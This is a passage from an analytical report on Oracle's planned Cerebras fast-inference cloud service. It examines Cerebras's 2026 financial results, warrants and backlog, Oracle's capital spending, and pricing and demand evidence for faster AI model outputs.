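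The 90% figure is a share of megawatts, so it mostly reflects large GPU sites and is not the probability that the Cerebras service will open on time. An entire first Cerebras installation could be late and barely change the figure. The remaining 10% of 400 megawatts is 40 megawatts, enough for about 1,600 Cerebras wafers at Xie and colleagues' estimate of 40 per megawatt.

Oracle's experience of securing power, preparing buildings, connecting hardware to its network and keeping customers' data apart applies to any machine. Deutscher reports that Google's TPUs at Oracle will exchange data with one another over Google's own links and reach the rest of the data centre through Acceleron, which separates customers in hardware. If Oracle can connect Cerebras machines in a similar way, it will not have to design a new security system for them. Amazon also planned to use its existing security and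 networking, but still missed its first date.

Oracle's record with AMD is a poor guide to the rest of the work. Oracle had offered AMD's MI300X GPUs since 2024 and had made the newer MI355X generally available by October 2025, so its staff knew AMD's software before Helios arrived. It has no comparable public history with Cerebras, whose machines need their own software and cooling water and contain wafers that are hard to replace on site. Oracle will need spare parts, trained staff and a procedure for moving customers' work when a wafer fails. Cerebras could remove much of the difficulty by lending its engineers or operating the machines itself in Oracle's buildings, but the companies have not said who will do this work.

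The Positron deployment is a closer precedent, since it also involves a start-up's inference machines. But Oracle has published little about the deployment's size, opening date or reliability, so it adds almost nothing to a forecast. Oracle's Google TPU service will be a better test if it opens before the Cerebras service. Work on TPUs could also take engineers' attention away from Cerebras, because Oracle may have to introduce both, along with SambaNova systems and Jalapeño chips, at around the same time.

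The AMD case is more useful as a warning that Oracle could launch on time in 2027 with only a handful of Cerebras machines and add the rest much later. A customer that needs a lot of capacity by a certain date should therefore put both the amount and the date in its contract. Oracle's notice at the end of the AMD announcement described its product plans as "not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality".

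## Company accounts: whether Cerebras can supply and Oracle can pay

Cerebras can probably build enough machines for a modest first installation at Oracle in 2027, and Oracle could pay for one with well under 1% of its yearly capital budget. Cerebras has a greater shortage of data centre space than of machines. Oracle is spending about as much on construction and equipment as it earns in revenue, so it has reason to let someone else pay for the hardware. The two companies' accounts don't give the size of the order, but they put limits on it.

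### Reported and core revenue

Cerebras published its third-quarter 2026 results on 12 November. Revenue under standard US accounting rules was $210.8 million, up 55% from a year earlier. Core revenue, the company's own preferred measure, was $230.9 million, up 70%.

Cerebras makes two adjustments to get from one to the other. It first subtracts pass-through revenue, which is money that some customers repay for data centre costs Cerebras has paid on their behalf. It earns almost nothing on this revenue. In the second quarter, it received $14.5 million and spent $14.1 million. It then adds back the accounting cost of warrants it has given to customers.

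| 2026, $ million | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware revenue, reported | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| Cloud and other services, reported | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Total reported revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Less pass-through revenue | 4.1 | 14.5 | about 16.3 |
| Plus cost of customer warrants | 2.1 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |

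The third-quarter warrant figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), and the pass-through figure follows from the others by subtraction.

Analysts had expected $214.7 million for the quarter. 24/7 Wall St. compared that with reported revenue and concluded that Cerebras had narrowly missed it, while Wheatley compared it with core revenue and concluded that Cerebras had comfortably beaten it. Wheatley's comparison is almost certainly right, because in August Cerebras had forecast core revenue of $214 million to $216 million, and the analysts' figure falls inside that range.

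Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) called Cerebras's profit a surprise, and 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, put core net profit at $29.8 million. But Wheatley gives a core operating margin of minus 14%, so the business itself lost about $32 million before other income. Interest probably made up most of the difference, since Cerebras held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, largely from its flotation. The core figures also exclude $155.1 million of share-based pay. Under standard accounting rules, Cerebras lost 67 cents per share.

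### Warrants, and whether Oracle received any

A warrant gives its holder the right to buy a company's shares at a set price. If a customer pays $100 million for computing and earns warrants worth $20 million by doing so, accountants treat the warrants as a discount, so reported revenue is $80 million and core revenue is $100 million. The discount costs Cerebras no cash, but it leaves the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Core revenue is therefore the better measure of how much computing Cerebras sells, though reported revenue better reflects what those sales are worth to its owners.

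At the end of June, Cerebras had $1.13 billion of these discounts on its balance sheet as customer warrants, up from $152 million six months earlier. It will deduct this amount from revenue over the coming years. The discounts affect hardware sales as well as cloud contracts. In the second quarter, they reduced hardware revenue by $28 million, about a third of the core figure.

OpenAI holds the best-known warrants. It can use all of them only if it buys two gigawatts of computing, according to the news site Claw Times. That is well over twice the 750 megawatts in its agreement.

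There is no public sign that Oracle received any warrants. The third-quarter accounts could not settle whether it did, because they end on 30 September, four weeks before the Oracle announcement. A grant made in October would first appear in the fourth-quarter accounts, for which InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* gives an expected date of around 12 February 2027. The terms of any grant may be more informative about the deal than its value, because OpenAI's warrants depend on how much OpenAI buys and Oracle's might too. Finding no warrants would be less informative, since Oracle may have asked for a lower price instead.

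### Cloud services and hardware

Cerebras used to mainly sell machines, and cloud services brought in only about 30% of its revenue in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, their share was 67%. Cloud revenue had grown by 265% in a year, while hardware revenue had fallen from $96.8 million to $68.9 million.

Renting out computing has also been more profitable per dollar of revenue than selling hardware, although the gap varies. In the first quarter, the core gross margin (the share of core revenue left after direct costs) was 53% for cloud services and 42% for hardware. In the second quarter, it was 42% for cloud services and 39% for hardware. Core cloud revenue rose 60% between those quarters, but the cost of providing the services nearly doubled.

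In June, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) linked the pressure on Cerebras's margins to a shortage of data centre space. A shortage can hurt margins as well as growth, because landlords can charge more and a tenant may have to pay rent before its machines are running. By the third quarter, the cloud margin had recovered strongly but the hardware margin was under pressure, according to 证券时报. Cerebras forecast a core gross margin of 47% to 49% for the fourth quarter.

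### The forecast for 2027

Cerebras has raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue twice since June, from at most $865 million to between $940 million and $960 million. Core revenue for the first three quarters totals $632 million, and the company forecasts $310 million to $330 million for the fourth.

Cerebras also aims to triple revenue in 2027, to between $2.8 billion and $2.9 billion. That would require an average of about $710 million a quarter, more than twice its forecast for the last quarter of 2026. Cerebras beat its own forecasts for the second and third quarters by 7% to 8%, but it was forecasting only a few weeks ahead, and much of the capacity for 2027 does not exist yet.

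Cerebras could reach its target even if Oracle's order is tiny, because contracts signed before 2026 could supply nearly all the growth it has promised. In its IPO filing, Cerebras listed a backlog of $24.6 billion at the end of 2025 and expected to turn 15% of it, or $3.7 billion, into revenue during 2026 and 2027, according to CNBC figures that Claw Times quotes. The company's forecasts for the two years total about $3.8 billion. The comparison is rough because the forecasts are for core revenue, while the backlog follows standard accounting rules.

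Most of that growth depends on OpenAI. Its agreement is worth more than $20 billion, which would be about four-fifths of Cerebras's $25.4 billion backlog at the end of June if Cerebras had earned little of it by then. Dependence on OpenAI has largely replaced the company's earlier dependence on G42. In its August release, Cerebras warned investors about its reliance on a few significant customers and named OpenAI, G42, Amazon Web Services and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Oracle would have to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing a year to reduce that reliance much.

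### Data centre space and manufacturing

Cerebras's finance chief, Bob Komin, has said that data centre space limits its cloud revenue. In August Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. In November InTickers put the figure at 700 megawatts and described it as gross capacity, which normally includes power for cooling and other overheads. Even if all 700 megawatts went to the computers, that would be less than OpenAI alone has agreed to take over the next several years, and Cerebras has also signed capacity agreements with the coding companies Cognition and Lovable.

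Manufacturing looks easier. Cerebras said in August that its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold during 2026, with new lines at three contract manufacturers, and that it had secured the wafers it needed from the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Its design avoids stacked memory, the advanced packaging that joins such memory to a processor, and TSMC's 3-nanometre production process, all of which were in short supply.

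These are the company's own statements, and Cerebras did not say how many machines a tenfold increase would produce. Its inventories at the end of June were $32.7 million, enough for about eight weeks of hardware sales at that quarter's pace, so it would have to build new machines to fill any sizeable Oracle order. It would also be introducing new models at the time. In November, 证券时报 described the CS-4 as close to volume production, and InTickers gives early summer 2027 as the target for the CS-5. Shipments of new machines often start slowly, and Oracle might be waiting for either model.

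Wheatley concluded that other customers should not have to wait long for their orders, since much of the backlog belongs to OpenAI. This would follow if Cerebras had set aside separate factories and buildings for OpenAI, but if all customers share the same supply, a very large one makes the others wait longer. Cerebras lists failure to meet its obligations to OpenAI as a business risk and has so far given no such warning about Oracle, so it would probably supply OpenAI first in a shortage.

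### What Cerebras would gain and lose by selling machines

Putting machines in Oracle's buildings would get around the shortage of space, because Cerebras would need no new lease or power connection. If the first installation were ten megawatts, for example, it would use less than a thousandth of the capacity Oracle has secured.

Whether it would also save Cerebras money depends on who owns the machines. SemiAnalysis estimates their price at $20 million per megawatt. At a hardware margin of about 40%, they would cost Cerebras about $12 million per megawatt to make, or $8.4 billion for 700 megawatts. That is nearly all the cash and investments Cerebras held in June, although some of the machines are already running. In the second quarter, the company spent $417 million on property and equipment, more than twice its reported revenue. Feldman told analysts in November that it was evaluating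 its financing options.

If Oracle bought the machines, Cerebras would be paid soon after delivery and could use its own money elsewhere. If Cerebras kept ownership and only placed the machines in Oracle's buildings, it would have space for them but would still have to find the capital to pay for them.

Selling has a price, which a rough calculation for one megawatt can show:

| | Machines sold to a cloud provider | Computing sold as a service |
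|---|---|---|
| Revenue per megawatt | $20 million, at about the time of delivery | $27 million, over several years |
| Core gross margin in early 2026 | 39% to 42% | 42% to 53% |
| Gross profit | about $8 million | $11 million to $14 million |
| Who pays for the machines at the start | The cloud provider | Cerebras |
| Who loses if they stand idle | The cloud provider | Cerebras, unless the customer has reserved them |

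The service figure comes from the OpenAI agreement, and a smaller customer might pay more or less. At these figures, Cerebras would give up $3 million to $6 million of gross profit per megawatt by selling its computers. It would also lose direct contact with the service's users, and Oracle would benefit if the price of fast answers rose. Selling may still be a good bargain because Cerebras has more demand than data center space, and it can't earn service revenue from computers it has no room to run.

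Feldman seems to want more such sales. He told analysts that long waits and rising costs for GPUs create an opening for Cerebras, "particularly on the hardware side". A large sale to Oracle would show up in Cerebras's accounts after delivery, since ten megawatts would bring in about $200 million, nearly three times the third quarter's hardware revenue. If hardware revenue stays near $70 million a quarter through 2027, Oracle either has bought very little or is using machines that someone else owns.

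### What the backlog can reveal about the Oracle deal

The small rise in Cerebras's backlog is a much better reason to suspect that its agreement with Amazon is small than to suspect the same of its agreements with Oracle and Microsoft. The press has treated it as a reason to suspect that all three are small.

The backlog is the revenue from signed contracts that the company has not yet earned. Under accounting rules, even a valuable agreement can add little or nothing to it. A framework agreement that lets Oracle order machines later adds nothing until Oracle places an order. Companies may also leave out contracts that last a year or less and some payments that depend on use, which could include a share of what Oracle's customers pay per token.

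The rise itself also understates new business, because the backlog shrinks whenever Cerebras earns revenue from it. It stood at $25.4 billion at the end of June and about $26 billion at the end of September, and Cerebras earned $0.2 billion in between:

**new contracts ≈ 26.0 − 25.4 + 0.2 = $0.8 billion**

Because the September figure is rounded, the third quarter's new contracts could be worth anywhere from about $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion. The top of that range is more than all the revenue Cerebras expects in 2026. By the same method, new contracts in the whole first half of the year came to about $1.2 billion, so the third quarter looks weak only compared with the OpenAI agreement.

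The September backlog cannot include the contract that Microsoft signed in October, but it may include Oracle's. The announcement in late October suggests that Oracle also signed after the cut-off, but Cerebras does not always announce a contract when it signs one. Its backlog at the end of 2025 was $24.6 billion, although its revenue for that year was only $510 million. Only the OpenAI agreement could account for so much, and Cerebras did not announce that agreement until January. Oracle could likewise have signed by September. In that case, its firm commitment was at most about $1.3 billion, enough for some 65 megawatts of machines at $20 million per megawatt, and probably much less, since other customers also signed that quarter. If Oracle signed in October, the September backlog gives no upper bound on its order.

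The press has a stronger case about Amazon. The June backlog included nothing from Amazon. Amazon had more than six months to place firm orders by the end of September, and it cannot have placed more than about $1.3 billion of them.

The backlog at the end of December will be a better test, though it will combine the Oracle and Microsoft contracts with any that result from the Nvidia agreement. A rise of several billion dollars would mean that at least one of these was large, but wouldn't show which. If the backlog barely changed again, it would be fair to conclude that neither Oracle nor Microsoft had made a large firm commitment by the end of the year, though they might still be paying by use.

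### Oracle's capital spending

Oracle is so much larger than Cerebras that the cost of the machines is unlikely to stop it from offering them. One report put Oracle's planned capital spending for the current fiscal year, which ends in May 2027, at $70 billion, while Reuters put it at $90 billion to $95 billion.

Cerebras computers would take only a small share of Oracle's budget for the year, whether that is $70 billion or $95 billion. Buying everything Cerebras hopes to sell in 2027 would cost about 4% of the lower figure or 3% of the higher one. A ten-megawatt installation would cost 0.2% to 0.3%.

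Oracle's total capital spending would equal about 78% of the $90 billion of revenue it forecast in March on the lower figure, and 100% to 106% on the higher. That is before it pays its staff, its electricity bills or interest on its debt. Oracle can't meet spending on that scale from its own earnings, so it has to borrow, lease or find customers who will pay.

Those arrangements may also explain why the figures differ, because a total that includes chips customers pay for would be higher than one that counts only Oracle's own spending. At $40 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, the gap of $20 billion to $25 billion would buy hardware for only about 500 to 600 megawatts, less than the 850 megawatts Oracle handed over to customers between June and August. This explanation is likely but not established, since a change of plan during the year could produce the same gap.

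### When customers pay for the chips

When customers pay for chips, as Oracle says they increasingly do, the effect on its accounts depends on the arrangement. For an illustrative Cerebras installation that costs $200 million, leaving aside the building, the possibilities are:

| Arrangement | Oracle's capital spending | Money Oracle must find at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle buys the machines | $200 million | $200 million |
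| Oracle buys them and a customer pays half in advance | $200 million | $100 million |
| Oracle rents them from a financing company | Depends on the lease | Little, followed by regular payments |
| A customer or Cerebras supplies them | None | None |

If a customer pays in advance, Oracle's capital spending stays the same but it has to borrow less. When a customer supplies its own machines, Oracle spends nothing on them but also earns less, because it charges only for space, power, networking and operation. Oracle's capital budget is therefore a poor guide to how much computing it will install. It could add many customer-owned Cerebras machines without the budget including their price, while any machines it bought would be included in full.

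An AI lab that wanted fast inference could plausibly pay in advance for a block of Cerebras machines. Ordinary business customers are much less likely to, since they usually rent by the hour or the token. To serve them, Oracle or Cerebras would probably have to finance the machines and bear the loss if they stood idle.

That gives Oracle a reason to start small even though it can afford more, especially if Nvidia customers are ready to prepay for chips in the same space.

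## Market evidence: who pays for faster answers

Some AI users already pay two to six times the standard price for faster answers from the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell faster versions of their models, so Oracle would be joining an existing market. The size of that market is hard to estimate, and so is the share that needs Cerebras machines, because GPUs also run some of the fast services.

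### How much time an agent saves

If an AI agent calls a model 50 times in succession and the model writes 1,000 tokens each time, the writing takes 500 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 25 seconds at 2,000. If reading prompts and running other software add 200 seconds at either speed, the whole task falls from 700 seconds to 225. The agent would then finish only about three times as fast with a model that writes 20 times as fast.

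The table shows the total time in seconds for the same 50,000 tokens, with different amounts of other work.

| Tokens per second | 20 seconds of other work | 200 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 520 | 700 | 2,500 |
| 250 | 220 | 400 | 2,200 |
| 800 | 83 | 263 | 2,063 |
| 2,000 | 45 | 225 | 2,025 |

An agent that reasons at length about a contract it has already read might be close to the 20-second column, where the task finishes almost 12 times as fast. An agent that waits half an hour for a software test is closer to the 2,000-second column, where the task takes only 19% less time. The faster model saves 475 seconds in both cases. The value of that time depends mainly on whether anyone is waiting for the result.

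Most of the time saved comes from the first increases in speed. With 200 seconds of other work, going from 100 to 800 tokens per second saves more than seven minutes, while going from 800 to 2,000 saves only another 38 seconds. This is a problem for Cerebras, because its advantage is clearest at the highest speeds.

Bulk jobs such as summarising 10,000 documents gain little from faster answers, because a company can split them among many GPUs. An agent's steps are harder to speed up this way when each depends on the one before.

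### What faster answers cost

OpenAI charges more for faster answers from the same model. According to its price list, *Flagship models*, a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $25 in Batch mode, for jobs that can wait, $50 at the Standard rate, $100 in Fast mode, and $300 in Ultrafast mode, 12 times the Batch price.

Anthropic's premium for faster answers has fallen sharply. In February 2026, it launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at up to six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it now charges double the standard price for faster answers from Claude Fable 5.2. The advertised speed is the same in both cases, up to 2.5 times the standard.

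The last column of the table shows the percentage increase in price divided by the percentage increase in speed. Prices are per million output tokens, and speeds are the sellers' maximums.

| Service | Standard price | Faster price | Maximum speed | Extra price for each 1% of extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | $25 | $150 | 2.5× | 3.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast mode | $40 | $80 | 2.5× | 0.67% |
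| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | $50 | $300 | 8× | 0.71% |

Anthropic may have cut the premium because fast answers became cheaper to produce, because competitors appeared or because too few customers would pay six times as much. A service on OCI that was only two or three times as fast as normal would have to compete with fast modes at double the standard price. Standard services are also improving. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30% faster than its predecessor and costs 20% less, so customers can get some extra speed without paying a premium.

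A buyer can compare the premium with the value of the time it saves. This calculation assumes that the 50-call agent described earlier uses GPT-6 Astra at a standard speed of 100 tokens per second. It also assumes a speed gain of 2.5 times, the maximum that OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Mode | Cost of 50,000 output tokens | Time for the whole task | Cost of each hour saved, compared with the row above |
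|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2.50 | 700 seconds | – |
| Fast | $5.00 | 400 seconds | $30 |
| Ultrafast | $15.00 | 263 seconds | about $260 |

Employers would probably pay $30 to save an hour of a programmer's time. Far fewer would pay $260, though a trading firm or a company whose website had failed might. These figures are too low for a real agent, because agents process many input tokens and OpenAI raises the price of those tokens by the same multiples.

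Switching speeds can also cost extra. Anthropic keeps separate caches for its standard and fast modes, so a customer who first turns on fast mode partway through a conversation pays the full input price for everything in it so far. For a 500,000-token conversation with Fable 5.2, that input costs $8.

An upcoming OpenAI price increase could show how much customers value speed. Ultrafast mode on its newer GPT-6.2 models costs three times the Standard rate until 28 February 2027 and six times from 1 March. If GPT-6.2 Astra has the same speeds as in the example above, the cost of each hour saved by moving from Fast to Ultrafast would rise from about $50 to about $210. If use dropped only slightly, that would be strong evidence that some customers need the speed, but outsiders will know only if OpenAI publishes the figures.

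Artificial Analysis's November test of gpt-oss-120B is the clearest comparison of an open model on different hardware. Cerebras was the fastest of 15 providers and the most expensive per task, so it evidently believes some customers will pay more for speed. The test does not show how many do, and a customer who would pay extra for OpenAI's best model might not do so for a weaker open one.

### Fast services on GPUs

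OpenAI sells faster answers on both Cerebras and Nvidia hardware, so customers who pay for speed are not necessarily paying for Cerebras. In August 2026 it introduced Ultrafast, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines at up to 14 times the standard speed. By October it was also selling GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, which runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the standard speed, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026).

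Harris wrote the article for Nvidia's own website, but it includes supporting statements from two OpenAI managers. One of them, Uday Ruddarraju, said OpenAI had used its internal models to improve the software that runs inference on the GPUs. OpenAI could do this again, so GPUs may get faster without hardware changes.

The 50-call agent would gain little from running at 14 times the standard speed instead of eight. It would finish in about 236 seconds instead of 263, if the standard speed were 100 tokens per second in both cases. A service that writes long answers while a person watches would benefit more. The multiples come from different models, so they are a poor comparison of the two machines, but they show that a GPU can supply much of the speed that customers buy.

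Cerebras says that demand for OpenAI's Ultrafast mode far exceeds what it can supply. In November, its chief executive, Feldman, said that this had led to limits on use, according to Sina Finance's Chinese news bulletin *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026). Sina Finance also reports that the mode runs partly on Cerebras chips. OpenAI had said in August that it would widen access as capacity grew.

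A shortage is some evidence of demand, but it also depends on how much capacity there is. A thousand customers can exhaust a small installation, and Cerebras is short of data centre space. Feldman also has an interest in describing his product as scarce. A count of customers or of the tokens they bought would make the claim much more informative.

### Named customers and their uses

Prominent known users include coding companies such as Cognition and Lovable. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) quotes John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street as saying that the extra speed helps developers concentrate and get more done with the models. Fast inference is useful for coding because programmers often wait while the agent writes and corrects a program.

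When a system fails, OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast to read logs and help prepare a repair while the fault is still developing. Its researchers often run a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. OpenAI expects the faster model to let them fit several rounds into a working day. The company also suggests using it for customer support, online shopping and fraud detection, where a slow answer may arrive after the customer has hung up or the payment has gone through.

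In its second-quarter results, Cerebras described a different use at the security company CrowdStrike, where language models check business network traffic as it passes. The traffic can't continue until each check finishes, so a slow model would delay everyone's work. This is a stronger reason to pay for speed than a dislike of waiting, because the product may be unusable without it.

Cerebras also named the payments company Block, the design software maker Figma, the drug maker GSK and AlphaSense, which sells financial research tools. It said its service powers agents in industries from finance to life sciences, but did not say what each company's agents do or how much each company spends. Some could be large users and others could be running trials.

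All these accounts come from sellers, who choose which customers to mention. Cerebras's cloud revenue is a poor measure of what ordinary businesses want, because much of its growth comes from OpenAI. An independent survey of spending would be better evidence than more testimonials.

Customers can already buy fast inference directly from Cerebras or OpenAI, so Oracle would need to give them a reason to buy it through OCI. Companies that already keep their data and software on OCI may prefer to use a single supplier and avoid sending sensitive records elsewhere. Offering Cerebras through OCI could therefore attract customers whom Cerebras would struggle to win alone, but neither company has named one.

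### The dispute over market size

Dina says investors fear that fast inference is only a small niche. Cerebras's core revenue in the third quarter was about $231 million, roughly a quarter of 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales of nearly $100 billion.

The comparison is harsh, because Nvidia's sales include processors for training and for inference that isn't urgent. A small share could also be enough, since one per cent of $400 billion a year is $4 billion, more than Cerebras expects to sell in 2027. That could still disappoint shareholders who paid $185 a share, but Oracle needs much less, because a few large customers could fill a ten-megawatt installation.

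People who expect a large market point first to agents, which call a model many more times than a person in a chat does. Advice from the sellers of fast modes weakens this argument. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and urgent work, but standard mode for "long autonomous tasks where speed matters less". OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* tells customers to avoid it for large data-processing jobs and background jobs, partly because such jobs often do not need it.

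This advice is fairly credible, since both companies would earn more per token if customers ignored it, though they may also want to save scarce fast capacity for people who are waiting. The advice suggests that demand for speed will grow more slowly than the use of agents, especially if agents work unattended more of the time. But speed can also change how people work. Someone who leaves an agent alone for an hour might stay and guide it if the task took ten minutes, as OpenAI expects its researchers to do.

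Cerebras's new agreements with cloud providers are weaker evidence, because the deals may be small, as Wheatley notes, and Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft may only be testing demand.

Nvidia's decision to work with Cerebras is more impressive, because Nvidia knows the market well and sells competing products. Inquisitr quotes Tom O'Malley, an analyst at Barclays, who said the collaboration helped disprove the view that Cerebras's product is "a flash in the pan" or has a technical flaw. He also expected it to give Cerebras access to more customers. The agreement answers doubts about the technology, but it is weaker evidence of how many people will buy it, because Nvidia can sell GPUs for the prefill stage even if fast inference remains a niche, and neither company has disclosed any sales expected from the agreement.

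There is good evidence that customers will pay for faster answers, and demand could plausibly grow in coding, security and urgent repairs. The case for a very large market depends on agents doing much more work while people wait, and existing prices and testimonials cannot establish that this will happen.

### What the share price can show

Cerebras shares rose strongly on three days in the autumn of 2026.

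| Date | Rise | Other news at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October, Oracle agreement | About 9.5% | Oracle's agreements with Nvidia, Google and Intel |
| 12 November, third-quarter results | Almost 18% in late trading | A higher forecast and the Microsoft agreement |
| 1 December, Nvidia agreement | 19% to 27%, depending on the source and the time of day | An Nvidia developer conference |

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so these rises are evidence of investors' expectations, not of demand from Oracle's customers. Those expectations may be wrong, and investors knew no more than anyone else about the size of Oracle's order.

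To isolate the effect of an announcement, analysts first subtract the share price change they would have expected from the overall market movement. If other AI shares rose by 2% on 27 October, for example, and Cerebras normally moves in line with them, only about 7.5 percentage points of its rise would need another explanation. News about Oracle's other chip agreements could also have raised the price, if investors welcomed the signs of heavy spending on AI, or lowered it, if they worried that Oracle was buying far more from Nvidia and Google.

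The November rise is even harder to attribute because Cerebras's results, the forecast and the Microsoft agreement all came out together. 24/7 Wall St. credited the forecast, but the effects of the three can't be separated using a single price. A general rally is an unlikely cause, since 24/7 Wall St. reported that the S&P 500 fell by 0.26% that day and the Nasdaq 100 by 0.07%, though these figures are for the session before Cerebras published its results.

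The size of the October rise also suggests that investors were thinking about more than one order. On 1 December the data firm GuruFocus valued Cerebras at some $30 billion, about 32 times its expected 2026 revenue, according to Inquisitr. At that valuation, a 9.5% rise is worth nearly $3 billion, about as much as Cerebras hopes to sell to all its customers in 2027. Investors may have expected Oracle to become a very large customer or taken the agreement as a sign that other cloud providers would follow.

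The October and November announcements did not return Cerebras shares to their IPO price of $185. On 30 November, the day before the Nvidia agreement, the shares closed at roughly $100, about 46% below the IPO price. GuruFocus recorded a price of $126.11 the next morning, still 32% below it.

Worries about OpenAI soon returned. Prior (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* on 5 December that Cerebras's relationship with OpenAI was moving its shares more than any technology partnership announced that month. The share price is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of the Oracle service. If OpenAI cut its spending, Cerebras shares would probably fall, but Cerebras might have more machines to offer Oracle.
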